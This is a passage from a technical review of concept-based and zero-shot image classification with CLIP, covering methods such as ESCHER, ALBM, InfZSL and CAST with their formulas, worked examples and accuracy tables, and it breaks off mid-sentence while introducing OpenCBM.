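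*Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ESCHER, which combines such a search with pairwise comparison. ESCHER classifies a set of images, finds pairs of classes that often receive high scores on the same images, and has a language model add concepts to separate them. It then repeats the process, with a prompt that includes what the language model tried before for the same pair. Finding the confused pairs requires images of the classes but no labels.

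ESCHER raised accuracy on CUB from 62.00% to 63.33% with equal weights, still below the 64.83% of plain class names. It raised accuracy from 63.26% to 83.17% with trained weights, using Yan and colleagues' LM4CV, while tripling the number of concepts without comparisons gave only 66.09%. But choosing pairs of classes that the classifier confused seems to have contributed little. When Sehgal and colleagues left the earlier attempts out of the prompt, accuracy on CUB was 81.58% with the confused pairs and 82.41% with pairs chosen from random scores. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 86.73% and 86.76%, compared with 89.63% for the full method, so the drop there came from losing the record of earlier attempts.

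### When another class arrives

A caption that distinguishes class A from class B may not distinguish A from a new class C, because C may share the property that sets A apart from B. Suppose a classifier's classes are the house sparrow, the wren and the goldfinch. The sparrow's captions mention its conical bill, which separates it from the wren, and its brown plumage, which separates it from the goldfinch. If the house finch is then added, both captions fit its females equally well, because they are also brown with conical bills. Relative captions can even become misleading, since "smaller in size" describes a warbler compared with a tern but not with a hummingbird.

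The missing caption has to come from a new comparison between sparrow and finch, which might describe the female finch's breast as streaked and the female sparrow's as plain. Adding one class to an existing 200 takes 200 new comparisons, which cost about 16 cents at FuDD's prices. Because all captions are weighted equally, the new one makes up only a ninth of the class's score with a shortlist of ten classes and one caption per comparison.

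Sehgal and colleagues note that concepts added to separate one pair of classes can cause confusion with other classes in later rounds, which is one reason ESCHER has to repeat its comparisons.

A new class also has to get onto the shortlist, which FuDD chooses using class names. If CLIP can't match the name to images of the class, as with the scientific bird names that Pham and colleagues tried, the class may never reach the second round, however good its captions are. GPT-3.5 also can't compare two species correctly if its training data contained nothing about one of them.

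FuDD and the unfiltered descriptors from Lee and colleagues use no training images, so in one sense all their results are for unseen classes. But the language model had the full list of classes when it wrote the captions. Neither paper adds classes afterwards, or separates seen from unseen classes in the generalised setting. FuDD's ImageNet test is the closest to adding new classes, because many pairs of classes had no captions and the method used "a photo of a" with the class name instead. It still gained 0.63 points over ordinary descriptors with the large model. However, the pairs without captions were those that the small CLIP model rarely confused, whereas a newly added class would have no captions distinguishing it from the classes it most resembles.

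Ma and colleagues, Chiquier and colleagues, and Sehgal and colleagues all tested on the same classes whose images had shaped their descriptors. To include a new class, they would need images of it and would have to repeat at least part of the selection or search. PC-CLIP, by contrast, was fine-tuned on COCO and tested on other datasets, so its improved handling of differences carried over to flowers and bird species that COCO doesn't label. Its ordinary zero-shot accuracy rose on four of the five datasets but fell from 81.72% to 80.08% on CUB, where fine differences matter most.

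## ALBM, which carries attribute weights from seen classes to unseen ones

Classification by description can handle any new class because it trains no weights, but this means every descriptor counts equally, however little it helps. Zhang and colleagues designed the Attribute-formed Language Bottleneck Model (ALBM) to train weights and still handle new classes. ALBM assigns each weight to an attribute, such as colour, instead of a concept, such as "yellow belly". An unseen bird may not have a yellow belly, but it does have a colour, so ALBM can reuse a weight for colour learned from the birds in the training images.

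### A shared list of attributes

All classes in a dataset share one list of $M$ attributes, and each class has its own description for every attribute. Under colour, for example, the sooty albatross has "dark grey". If $c_{kj}$ is the text vector of class $k$'s description for attribute $j$, the scores and logits are

$$s_{kj} = \cos(v, c_{kj}), \qquad z_k = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_{kj}\, s_{kj}.$$

LaBo uses one list of concept scores per image for all classes. ALBM computes separate scores for each class from that class's own descriptions, so the prediction for horse can't rely on a spurious cue from the description of a truck. Adding a class requires $M$ new descriptions and leaves the other classes unchanged.

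This restriction lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on the same descriptions with and without it, using 16 images per class. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 77.2% when every class could use all the descriptions and 70.4% when each could use only its own. On CUB's birds, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 69.7%. They blame CLIP's image vectors, which they consider hard to interpret. Given the random-word test, another possible reason is the number of weights. CUB has 200 classes and 37 attributes, so sharing gives each class 7,400 weights, which is probably enough to rebuild a linear probe on an image vector of 768 numbers, while the 37 weights a class has without sharing are too few.

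### Making the list

ALBM derives its attributes from existing concepts, starting with the ones GPT-3 wrote for LaBo. GPT-4o goes through the classes one at a time and names the attribute that each concept describes, reusing earlier names where it can. It then merges synonyms, such as "nose" and "snout", and removes attributes that photographs don't show, such as smell. Zhang and colleagues also drop any attribute that few classes have a description for. Finally, GPT-4o writes the missing descriptions, so that every class has one for every attribute. An earlier method, CLIP-GPT, had a language model list the attributes that matter for a dataset directly, which produced only 7 for birds and 17 for ImageNet.

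The resulting lists have 11 attributes for CIFAR-10, 37 for birds and 55 for ImageNet. The 12 for Oxford Pets are fur, size, breed, appearance, body, colour, snout, head, legs, tail, eyes and ears. The classes in Oxford Pets are breeds, so it is hard to describe the "breed" of a beagle without naming the class. The aircraft list has a similar attribute, "variant". These attributes help to explain why some of ALBM's descriptions nearly name the class.

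Zhang and colleagues argue that attributes usually stay the same when new classes arrive. This is more plausible for attributes than for concepts, but it depends on the new class. If a parrot were added to the pets dataset, the attribute list would cover its legs, tail and eyes but not its wings, which would have to be described under "body" or "appearance". The published tests probably don't show this problem, because the attribute list for each dataset seems to draw on all its classes, including those later treated as unseen.

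### An image vector for each attribute

ALBM produces a separate image vector for each attribute, whereas CLIP normally produces one vector for the whole image. CLIP's image encoder cuts the image into patches and processes them together, and ALBM adds $M$ trainable vectors, called visual attribute prompts, to this input. Each prompt receives information from the patches but not from the other prompts. The patches receive no information from the prompts, so CLIP processes the image as before. The output for prompt $j$ is a vector $f_j$, and the score becomes $s_{kj} = \cos(f_j, c_{kj})$.

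To train the prompts, Zhang and colleagues minimise the following loss for an image of class $y$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(s_{yj})}{\sum_{i} \exp(s_{ij})},$$

where $i$ runs over the seen classes. The loss is low when the output of the beak prompt matches the right species' beak description better than it matches the beak descriptions of other species. They then keep the prompts fixed and train the weights $w_{kj}$ on the class labels.

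This loss doesn't force the beak prompt to use the beak. Every image of a species has the same beak description, so any feature that identifies the species will lower the loss, as in Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based model. A beak prompt that had learned to use wing patterns would give misleading scores for an unseen species.

### Averaging the weights of seen classes

An unseen class needs $M$ weights, one for each attribute. ALBM computes them as an average of the seen classes' weights, in which classes with similar names count more. If $n_i$ is the text vector of the name of seen class $i$, the weights of a new class are

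$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\, w_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(n_i \cdot n_{\text{new}})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \exp(n_l \cdot n_{\text{new}})}.$$

The shares $a_i$ add up to 1. Suppose the seen classes are tiger and horse, the attributes are coat, build and feet, and the name "zebra" has a similarity of 0.8 to "horse" and 0.6 to "tiger". The horse then gets a share of 0.55 and the tiger 0.45. With invented weights and scores for a photograph of a zebra:

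| Class | Weights (coat, build, feet) | Scores of the class's own descriptions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3, 1, 1 | 0.26, 0.18, 0.17 | 1.13 |
| Horse | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Zebra | 1.9, 1.55, 1.55 | 0.31, 0.27, 0.26 | 1.41 |

The classifier predicts "zebra". Averaging also keeps the zebra's weights on the same scale as those of the seen classes, which the hand-written zebra row failed to do. If training had doubled all the weights of both seen classes, the zebra's weights would have doubled too. If it had added 1 to both classes' coat weights, the zebra's coat weight would also have risen by 1.

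The same rule would fail in LaBo. There all classes share one list of scores $s$, so an averaged row gives

$$z_{\text{new}} = \sum_i a_i\, (w_i \cdot s) = \sum_i a_i\, z_i.$$

This is an average of the seen classes' logits, which can't exceed the largest of them, so for any image at least one seen class would score at least as high as the zebra. ALBM avoids this problem because it applies the zebra's weights to the zebra's own descriptions.

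### How evenly the rule spreads the shares

With only two seen classes, the average depends noticeably on which name is closer. With many, it hardly does. Take 100 seen classes, of which one has a name similarity of 0.9 to the new class and the other 99 have 0.6. Assuming name vectors of length 1 and the formula as printed, the share of the closest class is

$$\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9} + 99\, e^{0.6}} \approx 1.35\%.$$

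An even split would give the closest class 1%, so the new class's weights are very close to the plain mean over all seen classes, and every other new class gets almost the same weights. The similarity of 0.6 assumed for the 99 other classes may even be too low, since *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 between CLIP's vectors for text prompts. At 0.7, the closest class would get only 1.22%.

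CLIP divides similarities by a temperature $\tau$ before taking exponentials, but the published formula for the shares doesn't. If the released code divides by 0.1, the closest class in the first example gets 16.9%, and if it divides by 0.01, that class gets nearly 100%. Name vectors longer than 1 would also increase the closest class's share, since a length of 10 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues don't report the shares from their experiments.

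If the shares are as flat as the printed formula implies, ALBM treats unseen classes much like classification by description does, except that it gives them all the same attribute weights. Training would then carry over which attributes matter in general, but not which ones matter for classes similar to a given unseen class. The paper doesn't include a comparison with the plain mean, which would show whether the name similarities contribute anything.

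An older method deals with the temperature explicitly. Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesized Classifiers for Zero-Shot Learning*, also build a class's weights as an average, but over a set of "phantom" classes that correspond to nothing real. If $a_c$ describes class $c$ by its attributes, and phantom class $r$ has description $b_r$ and weights $v_r$, then

$$w_c = \sum_{r} s_{cr}\, v_r, \qquad s_{cr} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert a_c - b_r \rVert^2/\sigma^2)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(-\lVert a_c - b_{r'} \rVert^2/\sigma^2)}.$$

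For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos(a_c, b_r)$, so $\sigma^2/2$ acts as a temperature. Changpinyo and colleagues choose $\sigma$ by cross-validation. They also build the seen classes' weights from the same phantoms during training, so the phantoms' averages have to classify real images correctly. ALBM trains the seen classes' weights directly and averages them only afterwards. One could choose a temperature for ALBM by holding out some seen classes, without using any images of the unseen ones.

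### Accuracy on seen and unseen classes

Zhang and colleagues tested ALBM on nine datasets in the same format as CoOp, training on 16 images per class from half the classes. CLIP's results indicate that they scored the halves separately and not in the generalised setting, since its ImageNet accuracy was higher on both halves than on the full set. Accuracies with a large CLIP model, in per cent:

| Dataset | CLIP, seen half | CLIP, unseen half | ALBM, seen half | ALBM, unseen half |
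|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 69.9 | 60.1 | 91.9 | 27.8 |
| Flowers102 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 91.7 | 32.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 95.1 | 98.2 | 79.2 | 61.1 |
| Aircraft | 37.2 | 44.5 | 38.7 | 33.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 61.2 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 60.5 |
| Food101 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 59.3 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 93.7 | 90.8 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet | 77.2 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 73.9 |

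CLIP was not trained on either half, so its "seen" column only shows how hard those classes are. CLIP also uses the class names, which ALBM's descriptions are meant to leave out.

ALBM is slightly more accurate than CLIP on the unseen half of ImageNet and level with it on CIFAR-10. It is 50 points worse on flowers, 37 on pets and 32 on birds. Its harmonic mean for birds is 42.7, compared with 64.6 for CLIP, although its accuracy on the birds it trained on is higher than a linear probe's (86.4%).

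Compared with other methods that leave out the class names, ALBM does well. Its accuracy on the unseen half is the highest on all nine datasets. On birds, CLIP-GPT's descriptions reach 15.6% and Menon and Vondrick's 5.5%. Part of ALBM's lead comes from its longer and more complete descriptions, and the ablation separates that from the effect of training. Averaged over the nine datasets:

| Version | Seen half | Unseen half |
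|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no prompts | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| Trained weights | 74.0% | 57.5% |
| Trained weights and attribute prompts | 77.2% | 58.2% |

Training raised average accuracy by 23 points on the seen classes and by 3 on the unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues take the 3-point gain as evidence that the weights transfer. But CLIP with class names averages 75.3% on the unseen halves, 20 points above ALBM's descriptions before training, so training closed only 3 points of that gap. A small gain is also what one would expect if all unseen classes get roughly the same weights, since CARPRT gained little when all classes shared the same template weights.

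The average also hides a large loss on flowers. With equal weights and no training, ALBM's descriptions identified 54.9% of the flowers when all 102 classes were possible answers. After training, accuracy on the unseen half was 32.4%, even though there were only about half as many possible answers. The unseen half doesn't seem unusually hard, since CLIP scored 82.7% on it and 79.3% on the full set, and CLIP-GPT's descriptions also did better on the half. Training on some flowers therefore probably lowered ALBM's accuracy on the others by more than 20 points. With smaller CLIP models, accuracy also fell, from 43.0% to 26.5% and from 30.3% to 25.0%. On birds, accuracy was 25.0% over all 200 classes without training and 27.8% on the unseen half with training, but halving the number of possible answers might account for most of that gain.

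### Why flowers and birds lose most

For birds, a large part of the gap between ALBM and CLIP existed before any training. When Zhang and colleagues put the class names back into ALBM's untrained descriptions, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 66.5% on birds and from 54.9% to 79.9% on flowers. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) also found that accuracy dropped sharply when the names were removed on six fine-grained datasets. ImageNet's classes are mostly easier to tell apart in words, so the untrained descriptions already reach 64.6% accuracy and the learned weights need to add less.

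Zhang and colleagues attribute ALBM's deficit to CLIP's image vectors, because CLIP learned from web captions that often don't describe what is visible. That may explain why untrained descriptions do badly, but not why ALBM, with the same image encoder, reaches 91.9% accuracy on the seen half of the bird classes and 27.8% on the unseen half. Switching to a better encoder, from a medium-sized CLIP model to the large one, raised accuracy from 61.5% to 91.9% on the seen half but only from 22.0% to 27.8% on the unseen half.

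ALBM's weights may transfer poorly because some of them act as fixed bonuses for particular species. For both the black-footed and the Laysan albatross, the top attribute is size, and both descriptions begin "medium to large seabird with a wingspan ranging". The two texts presumably differ in their measurements, which CLIP can hardly estimate from a photograph. Zhang and colleagues list size with a value of 4.33 for the black-footed albatross and 8.74 for the Laysan. These values are too large to be cosine similarities, so they are probably weights. If both descriptions score 0.25 on an image, size raises the Laysan's score by $(8.74 - 4.33) \times 0.25 \approx 1.1$ relative to the black-footed's, whichever of the two birds the photograph shows. Training has balanced this bonus against the other weights for these particular birds.

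Averaging many such rows would give size a high weight for unseen birds too. Small differences in how GPT-4o worded their sizes would then strongly affect the result.

An unseen flower's name may be a poor guide to how reliably its colour identifies it, which is a problem when names are used to choose the weights. The pink primrose has a value of 3.92 for colour and the carnation only 1.75, which makes sense because carnations can be pink, red, white or yellow. Two closely related flowers can have similar names and descriptions but need different weights. A sharper temperature would therefore not necessarily help, since it would copy the weights of the nearest name more closely.

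The name vectors come from CLIP's original text encoder, so they at least avoid a problem with trained prompts. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) found that prompts trained on half the classes distort the similarities among the rest, for example by bringing "Sea or Lake" abnormally close to "Highway or Road".

Other methods also have trouble with unseen birds. On CUB, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 36.3% for its zero-shot classifier, compared with 62.3% for CLIP, and suggests that its fixed concept list may lack some of the attributes that distinguish birds. *CAST* (2026), which extends an existing classifier to new classes without training, similarly reports that it does better on animals than on birds because unseen animals share broad attributes with the seen ones, while the fine distinctions between birds mostly don't occur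 among the seen species.

### InfZSL, which selects concepts that some classes share

ALBM keeps every attribute for which enough classes have a description, whether or not it helps to recognise a new class. *Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts* (Ye, Gowda and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfZSL, which tries to select the useful ones beforehand. It looks for concepts shared by more than one class but not by all, because a concept that only one class has can't help to recognise another, and one that every class has can't distinguish any of them.

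For each animal or bird, a language model lists 100 visual concepts of at most three words, and repeats this five times. InfZSL then groups concepts with similar meanings into clusters. It compares meanings with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text alone, because CLIP's pretraining may have included pictures of the unseen classes. Let $o_{yq}$ measure how often the concepts in cluster $q$ occur for class $y$. InfZSL turns these counts into probabilities and computes their entropy:

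$$p(y \mid q) = \frac{\exp(o_{yq})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(o_{y'q})}, \qquad E_q = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid q) \log p(y \mid q).$$

The entropy is high when many classes share the concept. The transferability $T_q$ is this entropy divided by its total over all clusters. The discriminability $D_q$ is the $k$-th largest of the probabilities $p(y \mid q)$, with $k$ set to 3 for animals and 10 for birds. InfZSL ranks the clusters by the harmonic mean of $T_q$ and $D_q$, $2T_qD_q/(T_q + D_q)$, and keeps the top 60 of 200 for animals and 200 of 500 for birds.

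Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a fox, a giraffe, a zebra and a tiger. In their example, all four are furry, the giraffe and the zebra have long necks, and only the giraffe has horns. The fox alone has a sharp head, and the fox and the tiger have claws. If $o_{yq}$ is 1 when a class has the concept and 0 otherwise, and $k = 2$, the formulas give:

| Concept | Transferability | Discriminability | Harmonic mean |
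|---|---|---|---|
| Furry | 0.214 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| Long neck | 0.197 | 0.366 | 0.256 |
| Horn | 0.196 | 0.175 | 0.185 |

"Long neck" scores highest, as intended. The transferability values are nearly equal because exponentials of small numbers differ little, which is also why ALBM's shares are nearly equal. The ranking in this example depends mostly on the $k$-th largest probability, which is low both for concepts that all classes share and for those that fewer than $k$ classes have.

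InfZSL describes each class with a row of concept values instead of training a separate row of weights for it. It starts with a table that people filled in, with 85 concepts for animals and 312 for birds, and adds columns for selected concepts from a language model. Each added column records how often the concept occurs for each class. A model trained on the seen classes predicts the concept values from an image, and InfZSL picks the class whose row is most similar to the predicted values.

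With Ye and colleagues' own image model, the extra concepts raised accuracy on unseen animals from 69.6% to 76.6% and on unseen birds from 73.5% to 76.6%. With ZeroDiff, a stronger model that generates artificial training data for the unseen classes, the gains were below one point (from 87.3% to 88.0% and from 87.5% to 87.9%). The ablation compares the selection criteria on a simpler version of their own model:

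| Concepts | Unseen animals | Unseen birds | Unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human table only | 69.4% | 73.1% | 64.5% |
| Plus concepts chosen for discriminability | 70.1% | 74.1% | 67.2% |
| Plus concepts chosen for transferability | 71.1% | 75.1% | 67.2% |
| Plus concepts chosen for both | 73.0% | 75.4% | 67.0% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that transferability matters more than discriminability for unseen classes. The differences for animals and birds favor transferability, but they are only one point each, and there is no difference for scenes.

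InfZSL's accuracy on unseen birds is far above ALBM's 27.8%. Even in the generalised setting, where the seen species are also possible answers, it was 69.0% with Ye and colleagues' own model. The tests differ in several ways, including the number of seen species, which was 150 for InfZSL and 100 for ALBM. The most important difference is probably that InfZSL uses the human table and ALBM has no such table. Two methods in Ye and colleagues' comparison that rely on written documents about each class, I2DFormer and I2MVFormer, reached only 45.4% and 42.1% on unseen birds. Ye and colleagues don't test the language model's concepts without the human table, so it is unclear how well their selection would work for ALBM.

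InfZSL also computes its entropy over seen and unseen classes together, so it needs the names of the unseen classes before training. Adding a class later changes the counts and may change which concepts InfZSL selects, and the image model would then have to learn any new ones.

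## Predicting a new class's weights from its text

ALBM computes an unseen class's weights by averaging those of the seen classes with a formula fixed in advance. A function learned from the seen classes could replace this formula. Each seen class supplies one training example, its text paired with its learned weights. Once fitted to these examples, the function can predict a new class's weights from its text.

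### A linear map from text to weights

Romera-Paredes and Torr used this idea in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning* (2015). They scored an image with vector $v$ against a class with description $a_k$ by

$$z_k = v^\top M a_k.$$

This score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the image and in the description separately. The product $Ma_k$ acts as the weight vector of class $k$, so a new class needs only a description, such as a line of the animal table. With a squared-error loss on the seen classes' images, a formula gives the best $M$ directly:

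$$M = (XX^\top + \gamma I)^{-1} X Y A^\top (AA^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $X$ are the training images, and the columns of $A$ are the class descriptions. $Y$ contains 1 for each image's correct class and −1 for the others. $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ keep the entries of $M$ small.

*CAST* (2026) starts from a classifier that is already trained, so fitting the map requires no images. Let the columns of $B$ be the weight vectors of the seen classes and those of $T$ the CLIP vectors of their texts, each of length 1. CAST looks for the matrix $P$ that best turns texts into weights, with a penalty on large entries:

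$$P = \arg\min_P \lVert PT - B \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert P \rVert^2 = BT^\top (TT^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

A new class with text vector $t$ gets the weights $Pt$. Rearranging the formula shows how close this is to ALBM's rule:

$$Pt = \sum_i a_i w_i, \qquad a = (T^\top T + \lambda I)^{-1} T^\top t.$$

The predicted weights are again a combination of the seen classes' weights $w_i$, with coefficients that depend only on the texts. But the coefficients can be negative and needn't add up to 1.

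The paper applies CAST to ordinary image networks, but the formula works the same way for concept weights, so we can try it on the earlier tiger and horse. Suppose the text space has one direction each for "striped", "hoofed" and "orange". The tiger's text vector is $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, the horse's is $(0,1,0)$ and the zebra's is $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. With $\lambda$ close to 0, the zebra gets 0.5 times the tiger's weights plus 0.71 times the horse's:

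| | Striped | Hoofed | Orange | Logit for the zebra image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Horse | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Zebra, predicted | 0.29 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

The classifier predicts "tiger". The zebra's largest weight is for "orange", because the only striped class in the examples is also orange. With $\lambda = 1$, the value the paper recommends, the zebra's weights are half as large, and its logit of 0.55 is also lower than the horse's.

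### Why the map should hold for unseen classes

The argument for CAST begins with neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after a network has stopped making errors on its training images. Each class's weight vector then points the same way as the average feature vector of its images, so a map that predicts the average also predicts the weights. Of five network designs measured, only those built to align these vectors came close to perfect alignment. CAST still worked with the others, though less accurately.

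The paper assumes that unseen classes follow the same pattern, but complete neural collapse also spreads the classes out until every pair is at the same angle. If a network retrained with leopards reached that state, the leopard's weights would be no closer to the tiger's than to the whale's, and text could not be used to predict them from the seen classes. The argument therefore seems to hold only if collapse is partial.

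The next premise is that CLIP's text vectors and the class averages are linearly related. The paper supports this with a theoretical result about CLIP's training, which it extends to other networks by assuming that two networks' representations are linearly related if both are near-optimal for the same task. But CLIP learned from web captions, while the classifier learned to separate forty kinds of animals, so it is doubtful that they share a task.

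On seen animals, the map nearly matches the original classifier's accuracy, with 94.2% compared with 94.29% for one network. This is weak evidence that text predicts weights, because a linear map can fit almost any pairing of texts and weights when there are forty seen animals and the text vectors have at least 512 numbers. If random vectors replaced the text vectors, they would be nearly at right angles to one another, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula would return each class's weights at about half their size, leaving the predictions almost unchanged. Accuracy on seen classes would therefore barely depend on the texts, as with random-word concepts. Accuracy on unseen animals is more relevant, and it rose during CLIP's training as CLIP's validation loss fell.

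The last premise is that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in both spaces and that a class is a weighted sum of its concepts:

$$t_k \approx \sum_j \alpha_{kj}\, d_j, \qquad \mu_k \approx \sum_j \alpha_{kj}\, e_j,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average image vector of class $k$, and $d_j$ and $e_j$ are the directions of concept $j$ in text and in images. If $P$ turns every $d_j$ into $e_j$, it works for any class composed of concepts that the seen classes already express.

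The zebra meets this condition, since tigers are striped and horses are hoofed, but the prediction still went wrong. An ideal $P$ would map each concept correctly, but the fitted $P$ depends only on whole classes. It can separate "striped" from "orange" only if some seen class has one property without the other. Forty class vectors span at most forty dimensions, while the hand-made table for the same animals lists 85 properties. CLIP's text vectors also probably do not add up so neatly. Sam and colleagues found that the difference between two class vectors was almost unrelated to the vector of a text describing that difference.

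The part of a new class's text vector that lies outside the span of the seen ones has no effect on the predicted weights. *CAST* measures its length as the semantic extrapolation residual,

$$\rho = \lVert t - TT^{\dagger} t \rVert,$$

where $TT^{\dagger}$ projects onto that span. It is 0 for a vector inside the span and 1 for one at right angles to it. For the zebra above it is 0.5. Among the real unseen animals, the blue whale had the highest residual, and its predicted weights were the furthest from those of a classifier retrained with its images. Across four datasets, accuracy fell as the average residual rose.

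The residual is a useful warning because it can be calculated before anyone collects a photograph. But a low residual doesn't guarantee good weights. Two unseen gull species could both have a residual of 0 and still get nearly identical weights because their names are so similar.

### CAST's accuracy on unseen classes

When only unseen classes were possible answers, most combinations of eleven image networks and four CLIP text encoders identified 60% to 80% of the animals. Most identified only 22% to 36% of CUB's birds. One version scored about 70% on the animals, roughly the accuracy that weights averaged from two labelled photographs per class would give. Rewording the class texts alone changed accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

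In the generalised setting, the paper compares CAST with ICIS, which learns its map from text to weights by gradient descent. Accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | CAST, seen | CAST, unseen | CAST, H | ICIS, unseen | ICIS, H | CLIP baseline, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 89.6 | 46.2 | 60.9 | 35.6 | 51.6 | 61.3 |
| CUB (birds) | 85.2 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 | 56.5 | 43.1 |
| aPY (everyday objects) | 77.9 | 18.2 | 29.6 | 7.6 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
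| Flowers | 85.4 | 51.3 | 64.1 | 23.4 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

CAST does much better than COSTA, an older method that also combines the seen classes' weights, which scored 0.0% on the unseen classes of all four datasets. CAST also beats ICIS on every dataset except birds. The paper describes the CLIP baseline as a linear probe, but a probe has no weights for classes without images, so the baseline's figures may come from zero-shot CLIP. In that case, CLIP alone would recognise unseen animals and birds better than CAST.

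Some of CAST's success in this setting comes from how it compares seen and unseen classes. The penalty makes the predicted weights too small for a direct comparison with seen classes. If forty class texts all had a similarity of 0.75 to one another, $\lambda = 1$ would keep 97% of the weights' component along the direction the texts share, but only 20% along the directions that distinguish them. CAST therefore computes probabilities separately within the seen and the unseen group, then chooses the group whose top class has the higher probability. This rule fails when only one unseen class is added, because that class's probability within its own group is always 1, so the classifier would assign practically every image to it.

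### A null result for text similarity

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, tried to predict new classes' weights in CLIP-like models and ended up not using the predictions. Their main subject is classification with a few labelled images. They treat a class name as if it were worth $\kappa$ extra photographs, so the estimated centre of class $k$ is a weighted average of its images and its name:

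$$m_k = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,\bar v_k + \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\,t_k.$$

Here $\bar v_k$ is the average of the class's $n$ image vectors and $t_k$ is the vector of its name. The value of $\kappa$ is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how widely a class's images scatter and $\tau^2$ measures how far the name's vector tends to lie from their centre. The best value of $\kappa$ was 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core, a newer vision-language model. When $n = 0$, the estimate is $t_k$, the vector that zero-shot classification uses.

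This formula treats each class separately, so photographs of base classes can't improve the estimate for a novel one. Bensaid and colleagues tried two ways to overcome this limitation. They predicted the novel classes' weights from the base classes' weights through text similarities, and they trained a single classifier in which the novel classes had only their names as examples. Both times, the plain zero-shot classifier did better in validation. They don't report the accuracy of the rejected versions, so the predictions may have been only slightly worse.

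Their final method, TASP, therefore trains on the base classes and uses zero-shot classification for the novel ones. The table compares it with learned prompts, averaged over 11 datasets with 16 images per base class (accuracy in per cent). PE-Core-L is a larger version of PE-Core, and DINOv3 is a vision model trained without text:

| Model and method | Base | Novel | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with DINOv3, TASP | 88.8 | 74.3 | 80.9 |
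| PE-Core, TASP | 89.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| PE-Core, CoOp | 89.2 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| PE-Core, KgCoOp | 88.6 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| PE-Core, PromptSRC | 90.2 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| PE-Core-L, TASP | 92.7 | 88.9 | 90.8 |

Bensaid and colleagues conclude that "base-to-novel measures the zero-shot quality of the text head", the part of the model that turns class names into vectors. The TASP rows support this, since changing the model raised novel accuracy by up to 14.6 points without any training for novel classes. But Bensaid and colleagues acknowledge that training on seen classes can help a little. KgCoOp and PromptSRC, which keep their learned prompts close to hand-written ones, did slightly better on novel classes than PE-Core alone, though the PromptSRC figure is less certain because many of its training runs failed.

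The null result doesn't contradict CAST's results, because CAST had less to improve on. In CLIP and PE-Core, a class's text vector already works as its weight vector because the models were trained on a huge number of image-text pairs. A rule fitted to the base classes of one dataset has to improve on that vector to be useful. CAST works with an ordinary image network, which has no text vectors of its own, so even a rough map from text to weights helps.

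Different sets of concept weights can produce exactly the same classifier, and therefore the same accuracy, while explaining it differently. For example, equivalent sets of kestrel weights can give "long tail" a weight of 2, 0 or −1. If a linear rule such as CAST's combined the kestrel's weights with those of other birds to predict a new falcon's weights, the falcon's logits would be the same whichever set it used, but its explanation would depend on which set training happened to reach.

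### New concepts instead of new classes

A related problem is to keep the classes and replace the concepts, which means predicting columns of the weight matrix instead of rows. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou et al., 2025) does this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another. The hypernetwork takes a concept's text vector and produces that concept's weight for every class. A further step sets most of the weights to zero, leaving about 30 nonzero weights per class.

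Du and colleagues trained the model with GPT-3's concepts and then replaced the entire list with one from another language model. With a large CLIP model and no further training, accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | Original list | DeepSeek-V3's list | GPT-4o's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.21 | 94.89 | 94.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.63 | 62.27 | 59.67 |
| ImageNet | 80.62 | 51.70 | 50.56 |
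| Places365 (scenes) | 51.39 | 37.24 | 35.70 |
| CUB (birds) | 80.52 | 23.06 | 28.69 |

These results are far above chance, so the hypernetwork has learned some connection between a concept's text and its weights. The connection is weakest for birds, where accuracy fell by more than 50 points even though the new lists came from the same kinds of prompts. Some of the loss comes from the lists. For example, DeepSeek-V3's bird list had no concept containing "blue", and the model misclassified an indigo bunting that it had previously recognised by its blue colour.

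Du and colleagues report that the model adapts well to a new list of concepts after one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the training images). They plot the accuracies but don't list the values. Fine-tuning uses labelled images of every class, so it helps with new concepts but not with unseen classes.

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, avoid learning a rule altogether. Their model, OpenCBM, trains an ordinary classifier on image vectors that it keeps close to CLIP's. Users can then supply any list of concepts, and OpenCBM finds the weights $\alpha_{cj}$ that best rebuild each trained class vector $u_c$ from the concept vectors $c_j$:

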